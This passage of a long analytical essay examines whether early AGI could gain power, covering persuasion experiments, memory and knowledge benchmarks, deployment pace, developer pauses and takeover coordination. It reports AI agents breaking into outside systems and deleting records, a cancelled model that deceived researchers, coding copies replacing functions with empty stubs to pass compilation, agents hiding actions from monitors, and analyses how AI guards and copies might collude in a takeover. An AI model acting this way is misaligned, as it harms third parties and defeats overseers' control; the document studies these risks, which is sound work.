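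Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people about the policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

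Power over an institution requires much more than persuading people in a study. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. A general who receives a suspicious order can check it with colleagues, and a minister who changes her mind still has to win over the cabinet and find the money. Hackenburg and colleagues add that identity checks may keep an AI from reaching its targets, and that in mass persuasion the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is.

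An AI that worked with the same minister every day would have less trouble reaching her and could repeat its arguments before their effect wore off, but the experiments don't show how much influence it would gain. The researchers warn that AI systems with harmful goals could use persuasion on the people who are supposed to oversee them. They find the wider consequences hard to predict. Whoever controls the systems could gain influence, including AI companies, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

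Machines may also get authority without persuading anyone. Qureshi (2026) argues in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that AI systems would have a better chance of gathering the resources to disempower us if we had already given them crucial roles in the economy. A machine that people have assigned to place a company's orders, pay its suppliers and hire its staff already has some of the authority that Patel describes.

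## How today's systems compare with humans in recall, knowledge and multitasking

People disagree about whether any current system is an AGI, but today's systems already have some version of all three advantages in the Wikipedia sentence. Measuring those advantages is the best available test of the first of the four steps, that the first AGIs will start out ahead of humans.

### Weights, context and files

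A language model's longest-lasting memory is in its weights, which can't hold all the text it was trained on. Thirty trillion tokens of text take up roughly 120 terabytes, about 600 times as much as the 0.2 terabytes needed for a model with 100 billion two-byte weights. Training therefore keeps the patterns that help to predict text and loses most of the exact wording. A model may recite a famous speech that appeared thousands of times in its training text but garble a scientific paper that appeared once.

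The context window holds the exact wording of whatever the model is working on, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier words. But the model has to pick out the parts that matter for each new token, and this gets harder as the window fills up.

Everything else has to go into external files, such as a database or a folder of notes. A file keeps its contents exactly, but the model needs some indication that the file exists, and then has to search for the right passage and copy it into the context window. A person with a filing cabinet is in much the same position, so the machine's advantage here is mostly speed.

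### Finding a fact and keeping track

The usual test of a context window is to hide a fact in a long text and ask the model for it. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, about the length of four novels, the leading commercial models scored almost perfectly on finding facts. A person would need about 25 hours to read that much and would forget most of the details, so machines are far ahead of humans at this task.

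Yen and colleagues then tested two other uses of memory, state tracking and pattern learning. State tracking means keeping up with a situation as it changes. In one task there are 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls. The text lists thousands of swaps, and the model must say where the balls on one table end up. Each step is trivial and a person could do it with pen and paper, but missing a single swap can ruin the answer. Pattern learning includes tasks such as reading a chess player's past games and predicting the player's next move in a new position.

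The table gives some of the results in standard deviations above or below the average for all models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens.

| Model | State tracking, 8,000 tokens | State tracking, 128,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 8,000 tokens | Pattern learning, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.07 | 1.28 | 1.59 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.04 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.04 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 1.17 |
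| Simple guessing | −0.16 | −0.40 | 0.13 | −0.04 |

With inputs of 512,000 tokens, the leading models often did no better than simple guessing on the cup task and two similar tasks, and sometimes did worse. Their performance at pattern learning fell less, but that fall is more surprising because a longer input contains more examples to learn from.

Some of the failures are easy to understand. One model wrote out the swaps one by one until it ran out of space to answer. Another, which was predicting market movements, inferred from two examples that the answer always matched the last number in the data. When Yen and colleagues listed a simulated market's orders backwards, the scores of the models they checked hardly changed, which suggests those models weren't following events in sequence.

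The cup task is a little unfair to the models, since Yen and colleagues told them not to solve it with code. Any of them could write a short program that would track the cups without error. The weakness matters more in tasks where no simple program would help, such as working out from six months of emails who has agreed to what.

Other tests show similar problems, some in much shorter texts. In *General Decision Models* (2026), accuracy fell as inputs grew from 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, and all three models made the least use of evidence near the middle. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models handled the basic tasks well at 128,000 tokens, but performance "uniformly crashes" when the tasks get harder.

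Agents can also run out of space in their context windows. In *LOCA-bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 96 percent of the tasks when the description of its surroundings took up 8,000 tokens, but every agent's accuracy dropped quickly as the descriptions grew. Once a description no longer fitted in the context window, the oldest material was lost and the agents had to use their tools again to recover it.

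"Perfect recall" is a fair description of a file on a disk, and a nearly fair one of a model's ability to find a stated fact in its context window. It doesn't describe what a model remembers from training or how well it follows a long and changing situation.

### Learning that doesn't last

Developers normally keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. An employee may learn from a mistake within a few months, but such a model carries nothing from one session to the next except any notes that it or its users have saved.

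Notes help a model only if it can learn from them, and this was still hard for the models of late 2025. *CL-bench* (2026) measures how well models learn new material from their context and apply it. On tasks with more than 32,000 tokens of material, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best by a wide margin but solved only 16.2 percent. Newer models may do much better.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, shows how much a model's performance depends on what it can carry forward. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tested about 500 members of the public and found that people can solve every game. Leading models did very poorly at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7.

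GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, did far better. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The best score was 99.9 percent in a second set-up, where the model also kept its earlier reasoning and could compress a long history to make it fit.

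The difference was even larger when Astra did little reasoning at each step. At the low setting it scored 17.5 percent with notes alone and 98 percent with its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect seen earlier with an older model.

The fairer score for comparison with people depends on the purpose of the test. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago as they play, so the higher score seems to be the closer comparison. ARC Prize prefers the standard set-up for comparing companies' models, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. With the extra memory, Astra also needed fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96 percent of levels, so it wasn't winning by trying everything.

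But neither set-up changed Astra's weights. If someone deleted its notes and saved reasoning, it would have to work out the same game from the beginning, while a person who played it again a week later would probably remember how it worked. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, and adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### Knowledge and invented facts

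Machines have their clearest lead in breadth of knowledge. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are hard to answer even with a search engine. People with doctorates in the relevant subject get roughly two-thirds right, and by the end of 2025 the best models got more than 90 percent. Humanity's Last Exam contains 2,500 harder questions on more than a hundred subjects. The first models tested, in early 2025, got fewer than one in ten right, but by the end of the year the best answered more than a third correctly. Hardly any human expert could answer that many outside their own field.

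These exams mainly measure how often a model's answers are right. People who rely on those answers also need to know which ones are wrong, and a model that lacks the relevant information may give a plausible but made-up answer. A chemist with a question about medieval law would usually recognize that they don't know the answer and ask someone else.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured this by asking models questions about a set of documents, including questions about things the documents never mention. All 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens were less accurate with the longer documents, typically by about 10 percentage points. Invented answers were a large part of the problem. GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, invented answers to questions about things not in the documents 3 percent of the time with the shorter documents and 12 percent with the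 longer ones. The rate for Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, rose from 42 to 54 percent.

The newest models seem to make up less information, but much of the evidence comes from the companies that sell them. OpenAI's launch page listed Astra's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent. The figure changed to 2 percent later that day and then back to 4.2 percent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

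Even a low rate of invented claims causes trouble in long work. If 4.2 percent of a model's claims were invented, independently of one another, a report with 100 claims would contain about four invented ones, and only about one report in 70 would contain none. A reader couldn't tell which claims were false without checking all 100. The machine could draw on far more knowledge than any human adviser, but its users would spend much of the time it saved checking its claims.

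### One mind or many copies

Multitasking can mean one mind doing several things at once, or dividing the tasks among many minds. A single copy of a language model doesn't do several things at once very well. It writes one token at a time, so it has to switch between tasks, as a person does, and keep track of its progress on each.

One task in LEAPS tests multitasking directly. The model reads a log from several AI development projects running side by side, then must give the next useful command for one of them. Each project has its own steps, such as training several versions of a model, comparing them and releasing the best one. Across all 30 models and lengths up to 128,000 tokens, the average score was only 36 percent. That average includes many small models, and the best models did better, but language models clearly don't acquire the ability to keep track of parallel projects automatically.

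Running many copies works much better, at least when the job splits easily into parts. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used copies of Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust. Sumner co-founded Bun and works at Anthropic. The original had 535,496 lines of code, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner finished the translation in 11 days, using about 50 automated workflows, and estimated that a small team would have needed a year.

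The first translation took 64 copies about two days, but it didn't compile. According to Bun's own account, a program then listed about 16,000 errors and divided them among 16 groups of four copies. In each group, one copy fixed errors, two looked for faults in its work and one applied their corrections. The copies then worked through the failing tests in much the same way. At first 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Within a few more days the tests passed on all six platforms that Bun supports.

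The copies also made the same mistake. When Sumner told them to get the code to compile, they began replacing the broken functions with empty ones, which compiled but did nothing, and added long comments to justify these workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Sixty-four human programmers would probably not all have misread the instruction in the same way, but no one could have corrected them all with one edit.

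Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that he spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. But he couldn't check everything himself, because the port added more than a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 5,000 hours to read them all, or two and a half years of full-time work.

He relied on the reviewing copies and on a set of tests with a million separate checks, which people had written for the original program. The port was an unusually favourable case because the old program already defined the right answer and a computer could check the copies' work against it. Most software work has no predefined answer to check against. The Rust version does seem to work, and by July Willison had found it running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on what he took to be millions of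 devices. Anthropic reports that individual developers there ported ten other packages in a month.

### When people have to check the work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief asked his engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. The technology chief measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2026.

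The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The changes also became larger, so developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. Not all of the increase came from AI. The researchers' main estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46 percent, but the size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much. Gains were much larger in newer code than in code from before 2022.

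The total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Limited human attention would have slowed the company if it had kept its old standard of review. Instead, machines did more of the reviewing, and people approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that this measure misses many defects, and it can't show whether anyone still understands the code well enough to repair it in five years.

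The gains were also much smaller than the increase in machine work. Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the extra spending probably produced better or larger changes rather than more of them.

### Reliability and judgement

How far a machine is ahead also depends on how often it has to succeed. METR measures this with time horizons. It times skilled people and runs AI agents on the same range of tasks, then finds the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put this 50 percent horizon at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Sixteen hours is about the longest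 horizon METR's tasks can reliably measure.

METR also calculates an 80 percent horizon, which is much shorter. Its first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were a 50 percent horizon of almost five hours and an 80 percent horizon of about half an hour. Suppose a project consists of 20 half-hour tasks, each of which must succeed before the next can start. An agent that succeeds at each task 80 percent of the time will finish the project about 1 percent of the time, unless it can notice its failures and try again.

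The gap between the two horizons means that a model with a 16-hour horizon can't simply replace someone who reliably completes two days of work. It doesn't prove that machines are behind, because people fail at long tasks too. The horizons are also based mostly on software and research tasks, and METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that AI abilities vary greatly between types of task.

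They also vary within a single project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. Each agent had six days to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, with $3,000 for running the model and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

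The agents were excellent at engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although most of the researchers the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre". The other objected that an agent had tried a few signals, found they failed and concluded that no signal could work.

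The agents mostly lacked judgement about what to do next. One planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods, but it stopped after five hours because the first method looked promising. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and these systems caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents usually responded by adding caveats to their claims when they should have rethought the research.

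Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, were on the team, so a sceptical result is less surprising from them than it would be from an AI company. But the team published the reviews, and a second attempt with GPT-5.6 Sol at one of the questions failed in similar ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

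The results fit the weakest-skill argument well. Today's models are far better than people at finding facts in a long text, have far broader knowledge, and can work in large numbers. They are worse than people at learning from experience and at judging whether a line of research is worth pursuing. If those are the last skills to reach human level, the first strict AGI will start with a very large lead in the others, though people will already be using savant systems with the same strengths.

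The weak skills may improve quickly. On ARC-AGI-3, the best models' scores rose from less than 1 percent to 62.7 percent within about six months, even in the standard set-up. An agent with today's engineering skills and a good scientist's judgement could have used the other half of its budget to start again, and hundreds of copies could have done the same.

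## Who decides how the machines are used, and how fast they spread

The first AGI would probably be a product. It would run on its developer's servers, cost a lot to operate and reach other computers only through connections that people had set up. Customers would choose which accounts it could use and which decisions it could make, and its developer could switch it off. So even if it were far ahead of humans when it arrived, it would gain power only as fast as people allowed. This is the deployment objection. Narayanan and Kapoor give one version of it with their example of a medical AI that still needs a hospital willing to use it.

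The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gives some idea of how the first generally intelligent machines might arrive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, possibly with this model, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Even if he was right, people still decided who could use it and for what. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a plan to limit the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Automatic monitors would also check Astra's reasoning and actions, and stop anything that looked unauthorised.

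High running costs would also slow the spread, though perhaps not for long. At its highest setting, Astra cost $6.24 per task on Artificial Analysis's index of model ability. Eleven weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored about the same for $1.01 per task, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). If the price of an AGI fell that quickly, one that cost $1,000 an hour at launch would cost about $160 eleven weeks later. A single price cut doesn't establish a trend, but cost looks like the weakest of the barriers.

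### Why people would grant access quickly

Critics of the deployment objection expect people to give capable machines access because doing so is profitable. An agent that has to ask for approval 50 times a day and waits ten minutes each time spends more than eight hours a day waiting. A company that stops requiring approval gets those hours back, and its competitors then have to do the same or fall behind. Something similar happened at the software firm that He and colleagues studied, where people reviewed a smaller share of the changes as output grew.

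The people who profit also wouldn't bear all of the risk. Suppose giving a machine wide access earns its developer $1 billion but brings a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society should refuse. But a developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion and it gains on average by accepting. Human control over how the machines are used is less reassuring if the people in control have this incentive.

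Developers are under pressure. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic had just said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed its stated safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Rivals quickly caught up with OpenAI's Astra. By the time OpenAI replaced it in November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had beaten it on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which launched at a lower price, had beaten it on Artificial Analysis's index.

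The objection also has little bearing on a machine's first user, its developer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages. Researchers train and test a model in isolated environments, then employees use it for practical work, and outsiders get it last. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, but it can do valuable work inside the company before any customer sees it.

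Anthropic's experience suggests that this internal stage is hard to control. By early April 2026, its staff were using so many autonomous agents that its usual ways of limiting access and watching for problems no longer worked well, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Around the same time, Gizmodo reports, the company said it would not release its Mythos model to the public because of the hacking risk. Withholding a model prevents customers from using it to harm others, but does not limit how the developer uses it.

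### How quickly firms are adopting AI

National figures fit the deployment objection fairly well, because at recent growth rates people would have years to see what was happening as AI spread. The US Census Bureau found that about 18 percent of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22 percent in July 2026, when it asked the same question. If adoption keeps growing by half a percentage point a month, half of all US firms would be using AI in early 2031. But adoption often speeds up in the middle. If the ratio of users to non-users keeps growing at the same percentage rate, AI would reach half of firms in late 2029.

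Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's August 2026 survey found that 40 percent of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37 percent.

A sceptic can take this as evidence that agents aren't yet useful enough to change much. It also suggests that companies don't wait for proof of profit before giving agents more work, as critics of the objection would predict. The profit figure can't settle the matter, because it counts each firm once no matter how much its earnings from AI grow.

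The bigger problem is that a count of firms gives a bakery and a data centre equal weight. In a country with a million firms, five might build the most advanced AI, five might run the largest data centres and 50 might operate banks, power grids and telephone networks. If machines took over the important decisions at all 60, the national share of firms using AI would rise by at most 0.006 percentage points. Anthropic already had its tens of thousands of agents at work when more than three-quarters of US firms used no AI.

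The national average is close to irrelevant to a forcible takeover. It is more useful for judging gradual displacement, because people would lose their economic role only if machines took over work across most of the economy. It can still mislead, because a firm whose only user drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one that lets agents place its orders and pay its suppliers.

### What developers held back

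Profit and rivalry do not always stop developers from delaying a model that is ready to train or sell. Both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed such models several times in 2026.

| Developer | What it held back | How the delay ended |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to its training environments, for about a month from April | It rebuilt the system and checked each repaired environment before using it again |
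| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models, for two weeks in the summer | Some training resumed with stricter isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | It restarted the run on August 28 |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments, for several weeks | Most were running again by August 31, while others still needed checks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days in September | It resumed on October 1 without access to the live internet |
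| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on November 17 |

The delays and added security work took money, computing power and staff time from the companies. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" from the new security rules, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work and stopped developing most new features for a time.

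But the pauses were short, and some work continued during each. During OpenAI's August pause, for example, smaller training runs and product work went on. OpenAI's two training pauses totaled 25 days, about half the seven weeks that a model typically spends at the top of Epoch AI's index. That is long enough for a company to lose first place. But if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, they improve by only about 8 percent in 25 days. A pause of this length by one company may change who builds the first AGI, but it would barely delay its arrival.

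OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a developer will hold back a finished product. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks. OpenAI itself said, more mildly, that the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

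OpenAI began selling a replacement about seven weeks later. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the launch came days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. The new model was cheaper to use but had stricter limits on hacking work, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) says might hinder some legitimate security research. Both sides of the argument can cite the case, since OpenAI gave up some sales for safety but returned to the market quickly.

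The episode also shows why each new model needs its own tests. Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI called it its most aligned model, meaning that its behaviour best matched what its developers intended. In one test, models could cheat on a hard task by attacking the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. Yet Astra's successor was more deceptive than Astra in some internal tests, according to S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra*.

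In all these cases the companies made the decision themselves. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may review a safety decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for firmer rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. Anthropic wants the industry to have a way to slow down together that outsiders could verify, because one company's caution doesn't stop the others from racing. These requests support the critics' point about rivalry, since they come from companies under competitive pressure.

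### Access that nobody granted

The deployment objection assumes that a machine stays within the access people give it. In 2026, several didn't.

The most serious cases at Anthropic happened during tests of hacking skill, in which Claude ran without its usual safeguards and had to find a secret on a practice target. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic found four such incidents:

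- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, then stopped when it worked out that they were real.
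- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to end its task.

Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a batch of records, so the company didn't discover the January incident involving Opus 4.6 until August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It notified the organisations affected and agreed to let METR investigate.

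The first three incidents involved six test runs, or about one in 23,500 of the records in the first search. At that rate, a developer that ran 100,000 such tests a month would expect about four break-ins a month. Ordinary customers would probably see far fewer, because they don't ask Claude to hack anything and their version has safeguards. Still, an error too rare to show up in a small trial can happen regularly when a company runs many copies.

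Other organisations had similar problems. The UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions in its own hacking tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to slip malicious code into a public software project. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest involved Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Meta has also reported models escaping from test environments, according to the same article.

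Some cases were unrelated to hacking tests. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* describes one in which Claude Mythos Preview hit an error in a university's online science tool and exploited a flaw to run commands on the university's server. In another, a model sent the police a tip containing invented information, and their system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic said these incidents did little harm. It briefed the White House because some of them involved government websites, and it cut off live internet access for more of its internal tests.

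OpenAI's agents interfered with online services of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, in some cases while looking for public information. OpenAI says the agents took no private data in the incidents it has examined. The agents also got into an Australian government website, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

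Anthropic found no sign that Claude was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task in the four break-ins, and these incidents are a long way from an attempt to take power. They are still a problem for the deployment objection, because a machine can end up with access that nobody gave it just by working on a difficult task on a badly configured computer.

### Noticing in time

People could still stop these systems. When OpenAI discovered in September that a research model had reached the internet, it contained the model and halted training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents look for other ways out, and they found weaknesses in almost every service still connected in some way to the internet, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and now trains its most advanced models on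 stored copies of web pages. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says the agents found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity from its monitors.

But people can stop only what they notice. Anthropic learned of its four incidents from old records, so nobody had intervened to protect the targets during the runs involved, which lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two groups it had since fixed all the flaws affecting its products' safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

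Better monitoring would probably have caught most of the cases. Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the incidents and found them reliable. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic also found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use longer.

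Newer models are also better behaved, though not reliably so. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Even the research model that stopped itself may have done so by chance, because it usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the same incident.

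Responding quickly will matter more as machines improve. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying. If the staff can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the work. A response within an hour would have been quick enough to cut short any of Anthropic's incidents. But a machine working at 50 times human speed, within the range Amodei expects, could do more than a week's work in that hour.

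Keeping a machine offline avoids some of this risk, but it is difficult. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, has pointed out that physically cutting data centres off from the internet would mean posting research teams at sites around the world, and he doubts that the extra security would be worth it. Isolation is even harder after training because customers want agents that can use websites, files and company accounts, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's own behaviour once people start using it.

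Switching a machine off also becomes harder once people rely on it. OpenAI could halt its most capable models for 11 days in September and lose mainly research time. If thousands of companies had been using them to pay staff and order supplies, the halt would have disrupted all those companies at once, and OpenAI would have had much stronger reasons to wait until it was sure.

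## Whether the machines, or the humans, would act together

Switching off one machine is much easier if the others go on working for people. If no single AGI could defeat humans and all the machines working for them, a forcible takeover would need many machines to act together. People would have to act together too, since someone has to decide which machines to switch off and persuade their owners to do it.

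### The balance of power

Many people expect that several companies and governments will have AGIs, so any machine that tried to seize power would have to fight the rest. Karnofsky replies that this balance of power protects people only if some of the machines stay on the humans' side. He argues that if the machines have different goals from ours and are willing to work together, only the total numbers and resources of machines and humans matter, however many companies built the machines.

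A rough calculation shows how far each view is right. Suppose ten equally strong AI systems share part of the world's power, people hold the rest, and the stronger side wins. Suppose also that any system that doesn't join a takeover attempt fights for the humans.

| Share of power the ten systems hold | Systems that must join for a takeover to succeed |
|---|---|
| 40% | Even all ten would lose |
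| 60% | 9 |
| 80% | 7 |
| 95% | 6 |

While machines hold little of the world's power, a takeover is either impossible or needs nearly all of them to join. As their share grows, fewer have to join, but it still takes more than half of them unless some help neither side. If ten machines share 80 percent of the power equally and three stand aside, five are enough. Real power doesn't add up this neatly, and an attacker that strikes first may need much less than half.

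Karnofsky also doubts that people would notice a coalition forming in time to stop it. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government but quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. Machines that planned this way would usually behave well until their chance came. There might be scattered incidents, but he doesn't expect those to make the whole world give up AI.

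His reply depends on the machines being willing and able to coordinate, which he assumes for the sake of argument.

### When the guards are machines too

Carlsmith explains how people could create the conditions for a joint takeover while trying to prevent a takeover by a single machine. Stopping a superhuman AI hacker may require an equally skilled AI to guard the network. Supervising an AI whose work nobody can follow may require another AI, and a country facing an army that uses AI may need one too. Each added AI makes it harder for one machine to take over alone, but also makes people depend on another machine.

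AI guards could join forces with the machines they watch only if they had a way to agree on a plan, and they may not have one if people can read every message between them. People could also give some of the guards' work to AI tools that don't pursue goals, or to ordinary technology that people can check for themselves. In some areas defence may be easier than attack. Carlsmith thinks that keeping machines from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat more capable than people, but he expects it to be difficult once they are far more capable and work in settings that people can't understand.

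Countries already live with a similar problem, because an army could often overthrow the government it protects if enough soldiers agreed to. Carlsmith notes that some groups of people may already have this kind of power, and he asks how much of our comfort depends on their good intentions and how much on other things. One of those other things is the risk of being reported, since a soldier who proposes a coup can't be sure that the next soldier will keep it secret. Machines would face the same risk only if some of them were likely to tell people.

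Machines might also join a takeover they hadn't planned. Carlsmith suggests that if one machine made a visible attempt, others might follow because they saw that the defenders were now weaker, wanted a share of the gains, or feared that a failed attempt would leave them worse off.

### Free-riders and copies

Sotala thinks digital minds could cooperate much better than people do. He starts from the work of the economist Mancur Olson, who showed in 1965 why large groups often fail to get something all their members want.

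Suppose each member of a group can do £100 of work that produces £500 of benefits, shared equally by the whole group. In a group of 1,000, a member who does the work gets back only 50p, so a selfish member leaves it to the others, although everyone would be £400 better off if they all did the work. In a group of four, a member who does the work gets back £125, so even a selfish member does it, whatever the others do. Small groups can therefore be better at cooperating than large ones.

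A machine that cared only about the group's total would count the full £500 and do the work in a group of any size. Sotala argues that minds could be free of self-interest, particularly if there were many copies of the same mind, because the loss of one copy would hardly threaten their common purpose. Such copies wouldn't need to use any resources to catch cheats. They should also misunderstand one another less than people do, since they attach the same meanings to words.

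In his IEET post, Danaher wondered whether cooperation would be so straightforward. He suspected that some capacity for self-interest might be a "good trick" for any superintelligent machine, and noted that even ants in a colony don't cooperate perfectly. Sotala himself says a machine might protect itself because it can work towards its goals only while it exists. This reason is strong if nobody else is pursuing the machine's goal, but weak if every other copy shares that goal and could carry on without it.

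Copies of one model can have different goals, because their goals depend on their instructions as well as their weights. If one copy negotiates for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, one tries to lower the price and the other to raise it. The two copies also have different information and different owners. To unite against people, copies would need a common goal that outweighed their instructions, perhaps one that training had accidentally given to all of them.

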